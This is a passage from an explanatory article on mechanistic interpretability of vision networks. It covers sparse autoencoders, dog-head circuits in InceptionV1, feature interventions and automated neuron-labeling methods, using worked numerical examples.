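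The handicap is also milder than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still get 0.6 of its length from somewhere else. A direction that starts out perpendicular to fur can end up as 0.8 of its random start plus 0.6 of fur, which is enough to carry a good deal of information about fur. In both versions that restrict the directions, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, and the descriptions are tested on how well they predict this. The random encoder is a harsher control, but about 30 percent of its features still had descriptions that predicted correctly more than 70 percent of the time.

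For image networks, the only comparison between trained and completely random SAEs is a visual one, using pictures that activated their features at four layers of CLIP. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer meaning than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. A set of similar-looking pictures is therefore weak evidence for a feature unless a random SAE does noticeably worse.

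### What the sum leaves out

A dictionary can also be incomplete. The 32,000-feature dictionary for DINOv2 captures just over 88 percent of the variation and leaves out nearly 12 percent.

The three-neuron example gives a sense of how much that could be. The squared length of (1.9, 1.8, 1.2) is 8.29. Leaving out the grass while keeping the other two coefficients unchanged gives a squared error of 1, or 12 percent of the total. Leaving out the nose instead gives an error of 0.25, or 3 percent, so a sum can capture 97 percent of the activation's squared length without including the nose.

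The effect on accuracy depends on what later layers do with the missing part. If they use the nose to tell two breeds apart, the missing 3 percent could ruin those decisions, while losing the grass might make no difference. Researchers can measure the effect by replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction, running the rest of the network and counting the additional mistakes. Work on language models routinely includes a test like this.

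Fel and colleagues tested image networks less directly. The last layer of a classifier has a direction for each class, and the more an activation points that way, the higher the score for the class. They compared each direction with the closest dictionary entry. For a vision transformer and dictionaries of 32,000 entries, the average similarity was 0.29 with a top-K SAE and 0.50 with a relaxed Archetypal SAE. Even for a perfect dictionary, the average could be below 1, because a class direction could be a combination of several entries. Still, few of the directions used to distinguish breeds seem to have their own entry.

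A larger dictionary helps to some extent. When Leask inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some duplicated existing entries, but others improved the result, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

### Regions and curves instead of directions

Perhaps dictionaries disagree because features are not single directions in the first place. In the later part of *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues propose an alternative for vision transformers, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. (A Minkowski sum of two shapes is the set of all points you can get by adding a point of one to a point of the other.) Features come in groups, such as animals, colours and textures, and each group has a number of landmarks, such as "rabbit" or "brown". An activation takes a mixture from each of a few groups and adds the mixtures up:

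**a** = Σ (w₁**p**₁ + w₂**p**₂ + …), summed over the active groups.

The **p**'s are a group's landmarks. The weights within a group are never negative and always add up to one. The requirement that they add up to one is the main difference from the usual sum. A dog's coat could be 0.7 brown and 0.3 white, but not 3 brown. More brown always means less of the other colours.

The idea comes from how attention works in transformers. Attention runs several calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head produces a weighted average of vectors from different patches, with weights that add up to one, and the layer adds the heads' results together. Fel and colleagues prove that the output of attention therefore has the proposed form. But other parts of a transformer also contribute to its activations, so the proof doesn't show that a whole layer's activations have that form.

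They call their evidence from DINOv2 preliminary. Mixtures of about ten landmarks per image rebuilt the activations at least as well as their SAE did. This is striking, but the landmarks were fitted to each image separately, while the SAE has to use one dictionary for all images. They also found that a straight line between two patches' activations soon leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close to it. The path is almost guaranteed to stay close, since it runs from one real activation to the next.

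If the hypothesis is right, a unique split is harder to find. Even someone who knew every activation a layer could produce usually couldn't tell which groups they came from. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of three line segments and also of two triangles. Fel and colleagues suggest looking for the missing information in attention weights and earlier layers.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) consider properties that vary continuously, such as temperature or the day of the week. In language models, the activations for such a property lie along a curve or a surface, which they call a manifold. An SAE can capture the whole manifold with a few directions that are active together, or tile it with many features that each cover a small stretch.

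The curve detectors of image networks are a good illustration, because orientation is circular. Suppose the activations for all orientations form a circle, and a dictionary covers it with four features, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Any point on the circle is an exact sum of the two features on either side of it. But features at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees would work just as well. The two sets have a similarity of only 0.71, so a test of stability would count them as different. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between training runs is of this kind.

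The SAEs that the researchers trained on Llama 3.1 8B needed far more features to rebuild a shape than its dimensions required, and the features overlapped. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. The researchers call this dilution. As a result, a single feature can look meaningless even when its group has an obvious meaning.

They didn't test image networks, but DINOv2 may be an example. By its last layers, information about a patch's position has shrunk to a flat, two-dimensional sheet, and three of the SAE's features indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Three is the smallest number of directions that can cover a plane without negative coefficients. The sheet would be a simpler description than the three features.

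### The case for a unique list

Some researchers dispute that the features are arbitrary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, only one efficient dictionary exists. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a dictionary. Then any other exact dictionary needs at least K terms for some activations, and one with fewer features needs at least 2K.

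In their informal example, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, this person would also need a word for "no sidewalk", so it would have been better to use "tree" and "sidewalk" from the start. Similarly, photos of empty lawns and of dogs on sofas should make a dictionary more likely to have separate entries for grass and fur.

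The proof depends on two conditions that may not hold for the dog photograph. First, features must occur in many different combinations. This is plausible for fur and grass but much less so for a dog's nose and eyes, which nearly always appear together. Second, the theorem covers only dictionaries in which no direction is a combination of a few others. A dictionary containing fur, grass and "dog on a lawn" fails this condition because the third is a combination of the first two, but SAE training does not rule it out.

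Peng and colleagues also test their theory's predictions on two models that turn text into vectors. If SAEs find the most common features first, those features should persist as dictionaries grow. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries with around 4,000 entries had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components. In some cases a general feature disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further, as the theory predicts. These results support the idea that common features are real, but they are weaker evidence about the remaining 30 percent, and they come from text rather than images.

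Other defenders accept that the list of features varies between runs but consider the variation harmless. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which the features that changed between runs contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and together occupied much the same part of activation space each time. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as "a pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than as the list the network uses. On that view, "fur plus grass" and "dog on a lawn" are both acceptable descriptions of the photograph, and the choice between them depends on what one wants to know.

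### Few features or many

In 2023, Hänni and colleagues proposed several experiments to test whether a layer has more features than neurons. One was to retrain only the weights leading into and out of a layer, from a new random start, and see whether methods that assume at most as many features as neurons, or methods that assume more, found the same features again. In a variation, the retrained layer has more neurons, and the original layer's features should reappear among the most important features of the wider one. Another experiment was to train pairs of networks, one with a filter that keeps only the few largest activations in a layer. If the filter forces each feature onto its own neuron, the two networks should perform equally well only when there are no more features than neurons.

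Another suggested test was to train an SAE twice, and it is now fairly clear that ordinary SAEs do not give the same decomposition each time. This hardly favours the "few features" side, because a method can be repeatable without finding directions that the network uses. Singular value decomposition, for example, gives the same directions every time it is run on the same data, whether or not the network uses them.

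Another proposal, made in 2023, was to insert some random directions into an SAE alongside learned ones and see whether training switches the random ones off. The random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues don't test this, because every direction in their SAEs was random or nearly so, and training had nothing better to use.

The last idea was that both sides could be partly right. Hänni and colleagues proposed an autoencoder in which a few entries are exempt from the sparsity penalty, so they can represent features that are always active, while the rest represent features in superposition. DINOv2 seems to fit this proposal, since its three position features are active on almost every patch and thousands of others are active only rarely. In the dog photograph, the exempt entries would then represent "left side of the picture", and the rest would represent features like "dog fur".

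## How a dog head is built from parts

The activations show which features the dog photograph contains, and the weights between layers determine what the network does with them. A circuit is a set of features in successive layers, together with the weights that connect them. Circuits also let us check a proposed feature in a way that reconstruction can't. If a direction really represents a dog's snout, it should get its input from features for the parts of a snout and feed into features for things that have snouts, such as heads.

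### Heads facing left and heads facing right

The best-known dog circuit is in InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues followed it across four layers. It assembles heads from eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. For three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. The pathways inhibit each other at each step through negative weights, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one. The network then combines the pathways in neurons that have positive weights from both and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces, a step Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases".

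To illustrate the inhibition with invented numbers, suppose a dog facing left produces 3 units of evidence for a left-facing head and 1 for a right-facing head, because fur and eyes look much the same from either side. If each pathway subtracts the other's evidence and a ReLU sets negative results to zero, the left pathway outputs 2 and the right pathway outputs 0. A neuron that adds the two then outputs 2.

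If the evidence were 3 on both sides, it would cancel and the final neuron would output nothing. This is why Olah and colleagues say the circuit has some of the properties of an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A dog looking straight into the camera could be a problem for this circuit. However, the parts of a head also influence the later head detectors through more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, and these may handle the frontal view.

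*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* reports a similar structure among learned directions in the same network. Two features in layer 4b, one for animals facing left and one for animals facing right, feed a feature for animal faces in 4c. This pattern evidently doesn't depend on treating single neurons as features, though other networks may not share it. The face feature then feeds three features in 4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two that seem to be for dog legs. So circuits don't always build wholes from parts. Here a face helps the network detect legs, presumably because legs near a dog's face are probably a dog's.

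### Where the snout has to be

Each connection between two channels in a convolutional network is a small grid of weights, one for each position in the later channel's window. When the earlier feature appears to the left of the window's centre, a positive weight on the left of the grid raises the later channel's activation, and a negative weight lowers it.

A hypothetical detector for a left-facing head with a neck has a window three positions wide. Its weights are (1, 0, −1) for snouts and (−1, 0, 1) for necks. A second detector, for comparison, has a weight of 1 at every position for both parts.

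| Arrangement | Detector with positions | Detector for a jumble |
|---|---|---|
| Snout left, neck right | 2 | 2 |
| Snout right, neck left | 0 (−2 before the ReLU) | 2 |
| Snout and neck both left | 0 | 2 |

Both detectors respond to a dog that faces left, so we can't tell them apart using photographs of such dogs, but we can by looking at their weights.

In InceptionV1, the weights of the neurons for a head with a neck look like the first kind. The head excites them only when it is on the correct side. The neurons that unite the two pathways also depend on position. Their regions of positive weight extend from the centre in one direction for left-facing heads and in another for right-facing heads, so the snouts of both end up at the same point. This matches the geometry of a head, which extends to the right of the snout when it faces left and to the left when it faces right.

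Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised by this, because training could have produced something much simpler. A neuron that responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would also respond to heads facing either way. It would respond to a pile of dog parts too, but ImageNet contains few of those, so there would be little pressure to avoid it. The finding means that a list of parts for the dog photograph has to include where each part is, because the coefficients for an eye, fur and a snout don't specify a head on their own.

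The published grids are slightly simplified. Many of these neurons are in branches where a 1×1 convolution reduces the number of channels before a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU between them.

### Seven tests of a claimed detector

The weights can be interpreted only if the neurons they connect are labeled correctly. Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for a label and apply all of them to InceptionV1's curve detectors. The dog-head detector in the table is the one that responds to heads facing either way.

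| Test | Curve detectors | Dog-head detector |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesise a picture that activates the neuron | Curves | Parts of a dog's head, in an impossible geometry |
| Look at photographs that activate it | Curves in the expected orientation, less perfect ones at moderate activations | Dog heads |
| Show it artificial examples | Drawn curves with many orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | A 3D model of a dog's head could supply them, but no measurements given |
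| Rotate the photographs and see whether a neighbouring detector takes over | Yes, and together the detectors cover all 360 degrees | Not reported |
| Read the weights that lead into it | Earlier curve detectors, arranged along the curve | The left and right pathways, in outline |
| See which later neurons use it | Detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces | Not reported |
| Write the weights by hand | Yes | Not reported |

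The last test is the most demanding because someone who has misunderstood a circuit probably can't rebuild it. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that handmade curve neurons behave similarly to the network's own across a range of orientations and radii. According to Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the handmade version has hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program filled in their weights.

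The evidence for dog heads is much weaker than for curves. It consists of pictures and an outline of the circuit, and pictures are the kind of evidence that did worst in experiments with people. Even for curves, the seven tests can't rule out that a neuron occasionally responds to something else, and Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

They planned to test the dog-head circuit by editing its weights. Olah's talk gives one result of this kind, in which removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. This fits the detector's label, but the slides include no error rates. If the label is accurate, the removal should not affect animals facing left, but the slides don't show whether it did. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the neuron matters for animals in general.

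### A head, a snout or a patch of fur?

Olah uses neuron 409 in layer 4b to show how hard it can be to label even a single neuron. The photographs that activate it show dog heads, but it could be a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a kind of fur that grows only on heads. Photographs of whole heads can't distinguish these possibilities, just as they can't distinguish an eye detector from a face detector.

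In the talk, Olah uses feature visualization to find out what the neuron detects. The synthetic picture has a snout, eyes and fur in a global arrangement, so he concludes that the neuron detects something more like a dog's head.

A synthetic picture that contains a whole dog face is good evidence that the neuron doesn't respond only to fur or only to a snout. It is weaker evidence about how much each part matters, because optimisation adds anything that raises the activation, even slightly. For example, a neuron might output 10 for a snout alone and 10.5 when eyes and fur surround it. Its synthetic picture would probably contain a whole face, but "snout detector" would still be the better label.

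Altered photographs could separate the three labels more cleanly. The table shows what each label predicts.

| Picture | If it detects heads | If it detects snouts | If it detects head fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Snout alone | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Head with the snout covered | Weaker | Weak | Strong |
| Snout, eyes and fur in the wrong places | Weak | Strong | Strong |

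The covering would have to follow the outline of each part, unlike the large squares Zimmermann and colleagues used. One could also read the weights from layer 4a, which contains detectors for dog eyes and fur. A head detector should have substantial positive weights for eyes, fur and snouts, each in its own region of the grid, while a snout detector should have little positive weight for eyes.

Neuron 409 is one of the clearer cases. Olah says the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. They had covered about 80 percent of the neurons in the early layers, so the share must have been much lower in the later layers, where neurons detect dog heads.

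### Cars among the dog neurons

The label "dog detector" can be correct but incomplete. Some neurons in layer 4d mostly detect dogs but also represent the car feature, which has its own detector in layer 4c.

Here the network separated cars from dogs and then mixed them again in polysemantic neurons. Olah and colleagues take this as a sign that such neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", meaning that they save neurons for more important uses and don't result from a failure to separate the two things.

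This makes circuits after 4c harder to read. If a "dog" neuron in 4d has a large positive weight to a later neuron, that weight may reflect dogs, cars or both. Olah and colleagues point out that when two connected neurons have five meanings each, a single weight covers 25 possible connections. An experiment that deletes a dog neuron in 4d could also damage the recognition of cars, so a cleaner experiment would remove one direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

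### Removing one feature and watching the answer

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this with vision transformers. They encode an activation vector with an SAE, change one coefficient and decode the result. They also add back whatever the SAE had failed to rebuild, so that its errors don't affect the outcome. If they change the coefficient zⱼ to zero, these steps reduce to

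**a**′ = **a** − zⱼ**f**ⱼ.

In the three-neuron example, removing all 0.5 of the nose from (1.9, 1.8, 1.2) leaves (1.6, 1.8, 0.8). Projecting this onto the nose direction still gives 1.6, down from 2.1, because fur and grass overlap with that direction. If later layers read the nose by a simple projection, the removal would have little effect on them. A small effect on the output therefore doesn't prove that a feature is unused. Absorption can mislead in the same way. If an entry for "dog on a lawn" already includes the grass, suppressing the "grass" entry does nothing, even if the network uses the grass.

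For their bird experiments, Stevens and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on a late layer of CLIP. They also trained a linear classifier that distinguishes 200 bird species with 79.9 percent accuracy. Then they picked features by looking at their exemplars and suppressed those features.

| Original answer | Suppressed feature | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
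| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case, the new answer is a similar bird that lacks the suppressed marking. We would hope to see this from part features. If all 199 other species were equally likely as wrong answers, this pattern would be a remarkable coincidence.

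When a classifier is unsure about a tropical kingbird, its second choice is probably another kingbird, so almost any disturbance could switch the answer to that species. The natural control would be to suppress a different feature by the same amount and see whether the answer changes in the same way. Stevens and colleagues don't report such a control or how often suppression fails. Their examples come from an interactive tool in which a person chooses the features. A revised version, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), calls the demonstrations "qualitative, falsifiable", which seems a fairer description than "rigorous".

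A second set of examples used DINOv2 and a linear classifier that labels each patch of a picture. The classifier scored 35.1 out of 100 for overlap with the true regions, well below the best systems. When the researchers suppressed a sand feature, the labels on the sand patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while those on other patches hardly changed. Suppressing a bed feature changed the bedspread's label to "table" but left the pillows labeled "pillow".

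Stevens and colleagues see the stability of the other patches as evidence that the features are nearly independent. If suppressing a feature means setting its coefficient to zero, the method partly guarantees this stability, because a patch with no sand in it doesn't change. The tool also allows negative coefficients, which would change every patch, so the same result would then be stronger evidence of independence.

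Interventions can correct a label. In the experiment with cars, suppressing a feature labeled "car" also removed a van, so the label was too narrow.

Sharma tested a few of the aircraft features by blurring patches of the photograph and by suppressing the features themselves, and measured how the class scores changed. Combining the two tests is useful because a feature that really detects landing gear should lose its effect when the landing gear is blurred. Sharma concludes that the features are relevant to the classes but only partly interpretable, since some are polysemantic and they match locations in the picture only coarsely.

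### Following a picture through a whole transformer

These interventions act on one late layer, so they show that a part matters but not how the network assembles it. Circuits are harder to trace in a vision transformer than in InceptionV1, because attention moves information between hundreds of patches and how much it moves depends on the picture.

Kim and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty with what they call a residual replacement model. In a transformer, each patch has an activation vector, the residual stream, and every attention step and every other block adds its output to it. Kim and colleagues describe this vector with SAE features at each layer. They use gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affects features in the next layer and, through them, the class score. They keep the most important features in the last layer, then work backward to the first, keeping the features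 in each layer that matter most to those kept in the layer after it.

For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the three strongest features in each of layers 0 to 5 are mostly for green. Features for round shapes appear among the top three in layer 6, features for round fruits in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. Another circuit builds a detector for the upper half of a curve from colour contrasts and lines, much as InceptionV1 does.

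To measure how well a circuit accounts for the network's answer, Kim and colleagues replace all the other features with their median activations and calculate

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (full score − score with nothing).

If the full network gives a class a score of 10, the circuit gives 9.5 and an empty circuit gives 2, the faithfulness is (9.5 − 2) / (10 − 2), or about 94 percent. A second measure, causality, tests the links inside the circuit by removing its features in an earlier layer and averaging the share by which its later features weaken. The table gives percentages for 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

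| Network | Faithfulness, features | Faithfulness, neurons | Faithfulness, random features | Causality, features | Causality, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, labelled pictures | 94.1 | 61.4 | 30.2 | 54.5 | 35.6 |
| DINOv2 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 27.5 | 54.8 | 33.9 |
| CLIP | 82.3 | 32.4 | 27.0 | 53.8 | 31.1 |

Features do far better than neurons, which is some of the best evidence that SAE directions are closer to the units these networks use. But the faithfulness figures, which measure how well a circuit reproduces the final score, are averages over circuits of many sizes, so the 94.1 percent doesn't apply to the small Granny Smith diagram with three features per layer. The causality scores, which test how one feature leads to the next, are much less impressive than those figures, since removing random features already weakens later ones by about a third.

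In the same work, Kim and colleagues measured the effect of removing part features. Many ImageNet photographs of freight cars show graffiti, and the circuit for "freight car" combines features for graffiti, containers and wheels. If the graffiti label is right, removing that feature should make the network less likely to mistake graffiti alone for a freight car. The researchers removed one such misleading feature for each of seven classes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network's ability to tell the real object from what usually appears with it rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9 to 84.8 percent. A method that examines all the training photographs of a class reached 0.917. This test is more convincing than the bird example because the researchers predicted the direction of the change and measured it over many pictures.

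For a dog's head, however, their method has a serious drawback. It averages each feature over all patches, which makes the circuits small enough to read but discards the arrangement of the parts. Such a circuit could list an eye, a snout and fur as the causes of "Labrador retriever" without showing whether the network would give the same label if those parts were jumbled. The method also captures attention only indirectly, through gradients.

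Each transformer layer contains an MLP block, a small network that processes every patch separately after attention has mixed them. A transcoder takes the block's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few features, so it can replace the block when the network runs. In a cross-layer transcoder, features from all earlier layers can also contribute to the prediction.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for two CLIP models. On average, the transcoders captured 85 to 95 percent of the variation in the blocks' outputs. The researchers then replaced the blocks and measured how well the model sorted photographs into 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows the results for one type of transcoder in the smaller-grid model, ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers.

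| Blocks replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.42 percent |
| All 12 layers, class token only | 80.86 percent |
| Last 2 layers, all tokens | 80.58 percent |
| Last 5 layers, all tokens | 80.44 percent |
| Last 9 layers, all tokens | 75.36 percent |
| All 12 layers, all tokens | 68.90 percent |

Replacing the blocks for the class token alone causes no loss, but the original network then still computes everything for the patches. The losses come from replacing the patch computations in early layers, because each transcoder receives the slightly wrong output of the ones before it. The other model, which cuts pictures into smaller patches, lost less, falling from 84.34 to 80.94 percent with the same type of transcoder. Ordinary transcoders, which use only their own layer's features, did about as well as cross-layer ones.

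The transcoders are least faithful in replacing the computations on patches in the early and middle layers, which is probably where a network assembles eyes, fur and snouts. Chatzoudis and colleagues also leave attention unchanged. A transformer needs attention to combine the eye in one patch with the snout in another, so even perfect transcoders would leave that step unexplained.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) include attention in *Seeing Through Circuits*, but their circuits connect whole attention heads and MLP blocks rather than nameable parts. To find the connections that matter for a class, they paint the object out of a photograph and fill in a plausible background. They then run the network on the original photograph, replacing the activations passing through one connection after another with those from the altered copy. They discard each connection whose replacement hardly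 affects the class score. The resulting circuits are up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods and still classify well. They show which components the network needs to recognise a class, but a single attention head may handle eyes, ears and much else.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders to trace how CLIP and DINO models get from concrete things to abstract ones in nearly 270,000 icons. For an icon that stands for "angry", the early layers tend to have features for colours and simple shapes, followed by features for things like fire or a face, and then the abstract idea. Intervening on these intermediate features changes the network's recognition of the abstract idea, which supports the view that the network uses them.

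Two of their choices make the circuits look tidier than the network may be. They label a feature only with things that are in the picture, so a feature that responds to both red and circles is labelled "red" in an icon without circles. This hides polysemantic features, such as dog features that also respond to cars. They also trace only positive contributions. In InceptionV1's dog-head circuit, this would keep the two pathways and the neuron that unites them, but would remove the inhibition that keeps left-facing and right-facing heads separate.

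## Giving a feature a name and checking it

Labels such as "dog fur" and "blue feathers" usually come from a person who has looked at a few pictures. Labeling thousands of features this way takes too long, and people tend to see what they expect. Researchers have therefore developed ways to choose labels automatically and to test whether a label predicts what a feature does.

### Comparing a neuron with hand-drawn outlines

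In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the places where a neuron is active with outlines that people had drawn of objects, parts and materials. They merged several existing datasets of these outlines into one, Broden, which has more than 1,000 labels, 234 of them for parts.

The method runs the network on every picture in Broden and finds the threshold that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. It stretches each map of activations to the size of the picture and marks the pixels above the threshold. It then compares this mask with the outlines for each label by calculating the intersection over union (IoU):

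IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the outline) / (pixels in at least one of them).

Suppose a neuron's mask covers 300 pixels of a dog photograph and the outline of the fur covers 400, with 200 pixels in common. Together they cover 300 + 400 − 200 = 500 pixels, so the score is 200/500 = 0.4. The actual method adds up the pixels over the whole dataset before dividing, so a single photograph where the two happen to match well has little effect.

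A neuron gets the label with the highest score, as long as that score is above 0.04. A cutoff this low is reasonable because common things can't score high. If fur covered 5 percent of all pixels and a neuron's mask covered 0.5 percent, the score would be only 0.1 even if every pixel in the mask were fur. In an example from the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, a dog detector in layer 4e of a network with InceptionV1's design scores 0.203.

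To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the patches that most activated each neuron in AlexNet and asked whether a label described most of them. They counted only neurons that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 82 percent of the human labels but only 37 percent of the automatic ones, because Broden has too few labels for simple colours and textures.

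The same method can measure how much better individual neurons match concepts than random directions do. When Bau and colleagues applied random rotations to the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of different concepts with a matching detector fell by 80 percent. Rotation preserves the layer's information, so a network can classify just as well with directions that match far fewer Broden concepts.

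Because the method chooses labels from a fixed list, it can give a neuron a misleading one. In InceptionV1, the best match for unit 372 in layer 3b is "cat", but the unit appears to detect left-oriented whiskers. A whisker detector matches "cat" because whiskers fall within the outlines of cats. If its mask covered 300 pixels, all of them on cats, and the cats covered 3,000, "cat" would score 0.1 and easily pass the cutoff. Broden also merges labels that differ only in position, such as "left" and "top", so it has no label for the direction the whiskers point. Many other units in layer 3b look like detectors for curves, boundaries or eyes, but weakly match whole objects that a network is unlikely to detect so early.

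A dog's parts may have the same problem. According to *Learned Features*, 95 channels of VGG, another convolutional network, get the label "dog". Some of these could detect ears or snouts, but we couldn't learn that from the label. In VGG's last convolutional layer, 193 of 512 channels match no label. These channels may be meaningless to people, or Broden may lack the right labels, as Bau and colleagues warn.

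### Combining labels with "and", "or" and "not"

Combining the entries of a fixed list can describe features that no single entry describes well. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for logical formulas with a high IoU. In the fur example, suppose the neuron's other 100 pixels all lie on a carpet that covers 150 pixels, and that 150 of the fur pixels are black and outside the neuron's mask.

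| Label | Pixels outlined | Shared with the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 400 | 200 | 0.40 |
| fur OR carpet | 550 | 300 | 0.55 |
| fur AND NOT black | 250 | 200 | 0.57 |
| (fur AND NOT black) OR carpet | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |

There are too many formulas to try them all, so at each step the search keeps only the ten best and extends each by one concept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this can miss the best formula.

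Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase was almost inevitable because longer formulas can fit more closely, but some neurons also got more accurate descriptions. The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and included tennis courts, baseball fields and several other places to play, so the neuron seems to detect sports fields in general.

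Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69 percent detected a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 percent were polysemantic. You often couldn't tell from the formula alone which kind a neuron was. One neuron detects vertical rails, but Broden has no label for them, so the neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a list of unrelated things. A "dog OR car" formula could describe two unrelated meanings or one visual property that dogs and cars share.

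These formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, because the mask leaves out everything below the threshold. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead divide the activations into several ranges and find formulas for each. This method suits an ordinary dog photograph better, since most of its activations are moderate.

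### Labels in ordinary language

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) replaces the fixed list with written descriptions. For each of about 20,000 neurons, three people looked at 15 picture regions that strongly activated the neuron and wrote down what the regions had in common. The paper's method, MILAN, uses a captioning model trained on these descriptions, which can then describe new neurons.

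Captioning models tend to prefer safe, vague phrases. MILAN counteracts this by choosing the description *d* with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d),

where p(d | E) is the probability that a person would use the description for these regions, and p(d) is the probability of using it for any neuron. Suppose the probabilities for "an animal" are 0.4 and 0.2, and those for "dog fur" are 0.3 and 0.01. A plain captioning model would choose "an animal". With natural logarithms, MILAN's formula gives −0.59 for "an animal" and −0.28 for "dog fur", so it chooses "dog fur".

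One neuron in the study is active on grass near animals but not on grass without animals nearby. Calling it "grass" would fit its exemplars, but the prediction for an empty lawn would be wrong. A free-text description can include the condition that animals are nearby. MILAN's descriptions of AlexNet neurons were also closer to human descriptions than Network Dissection's labels were, scoring 0.38 against 0.24 for textual similarity. But MILAN left the cupcakes out of its description of a neuron for dog faces and cupcakes, and it sometimes describes the surroundings instead of the marked region.

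*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without outlines or human descriptions. It uses CLIP to estimate how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each photograph in a large set. It then labels each neuron with the word that best fits the photographs that activate it, correcting for words that fit almost everything. The method labels all the neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes.

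Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on output neurons, because the correct label for an output neuron is the name of its class. In a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58 percent of 267 neurons, compared with 44 percent for Network Dissection with the same list of labels. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions were a good match for 65.5 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

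The test on output neurons provides little evidence about part labels, because those neurons stand for whole scenes. CLIP-Dissect also averages a neuron's activations over all positions before comparing them with the words, so a neuron for fur and a neuron for whole dogs could both get the label "dog". Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that the method sometimes gives a higher-level label than it should.

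More recent methods rely on larger multimodal models. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to improve a label over several rounds. The final label may still cover only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron. The image generator takes 88 percent of the computing time. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether multimodal models write better labels for channels and SAE features when they also see contrasting examples.

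### Predicting activations from a label

A label can fit a feature's exemplars well and still be wrong about other pictures. A stricter test is to hide the feature's activations on new pictures and see whether someone can predict them from the label. Researchers had already automated this test for language models, and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adapts it to images.

The procedure divides each picture into a 4-by-4 grid. LLaVA, a model that takes pictures and text, writes a caption describing the textures, shapes and colours in each square. A language model from the Gemma family receives the captions for five pictures that strongly activate the feature, along with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10. It uses these to infer what the feature responds to and writes a one-sentence label.

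The same language model then receives the label and captions for ten new pictures, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random. It predicts the activation in each of the 160 squares. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and about 0 for guessing.

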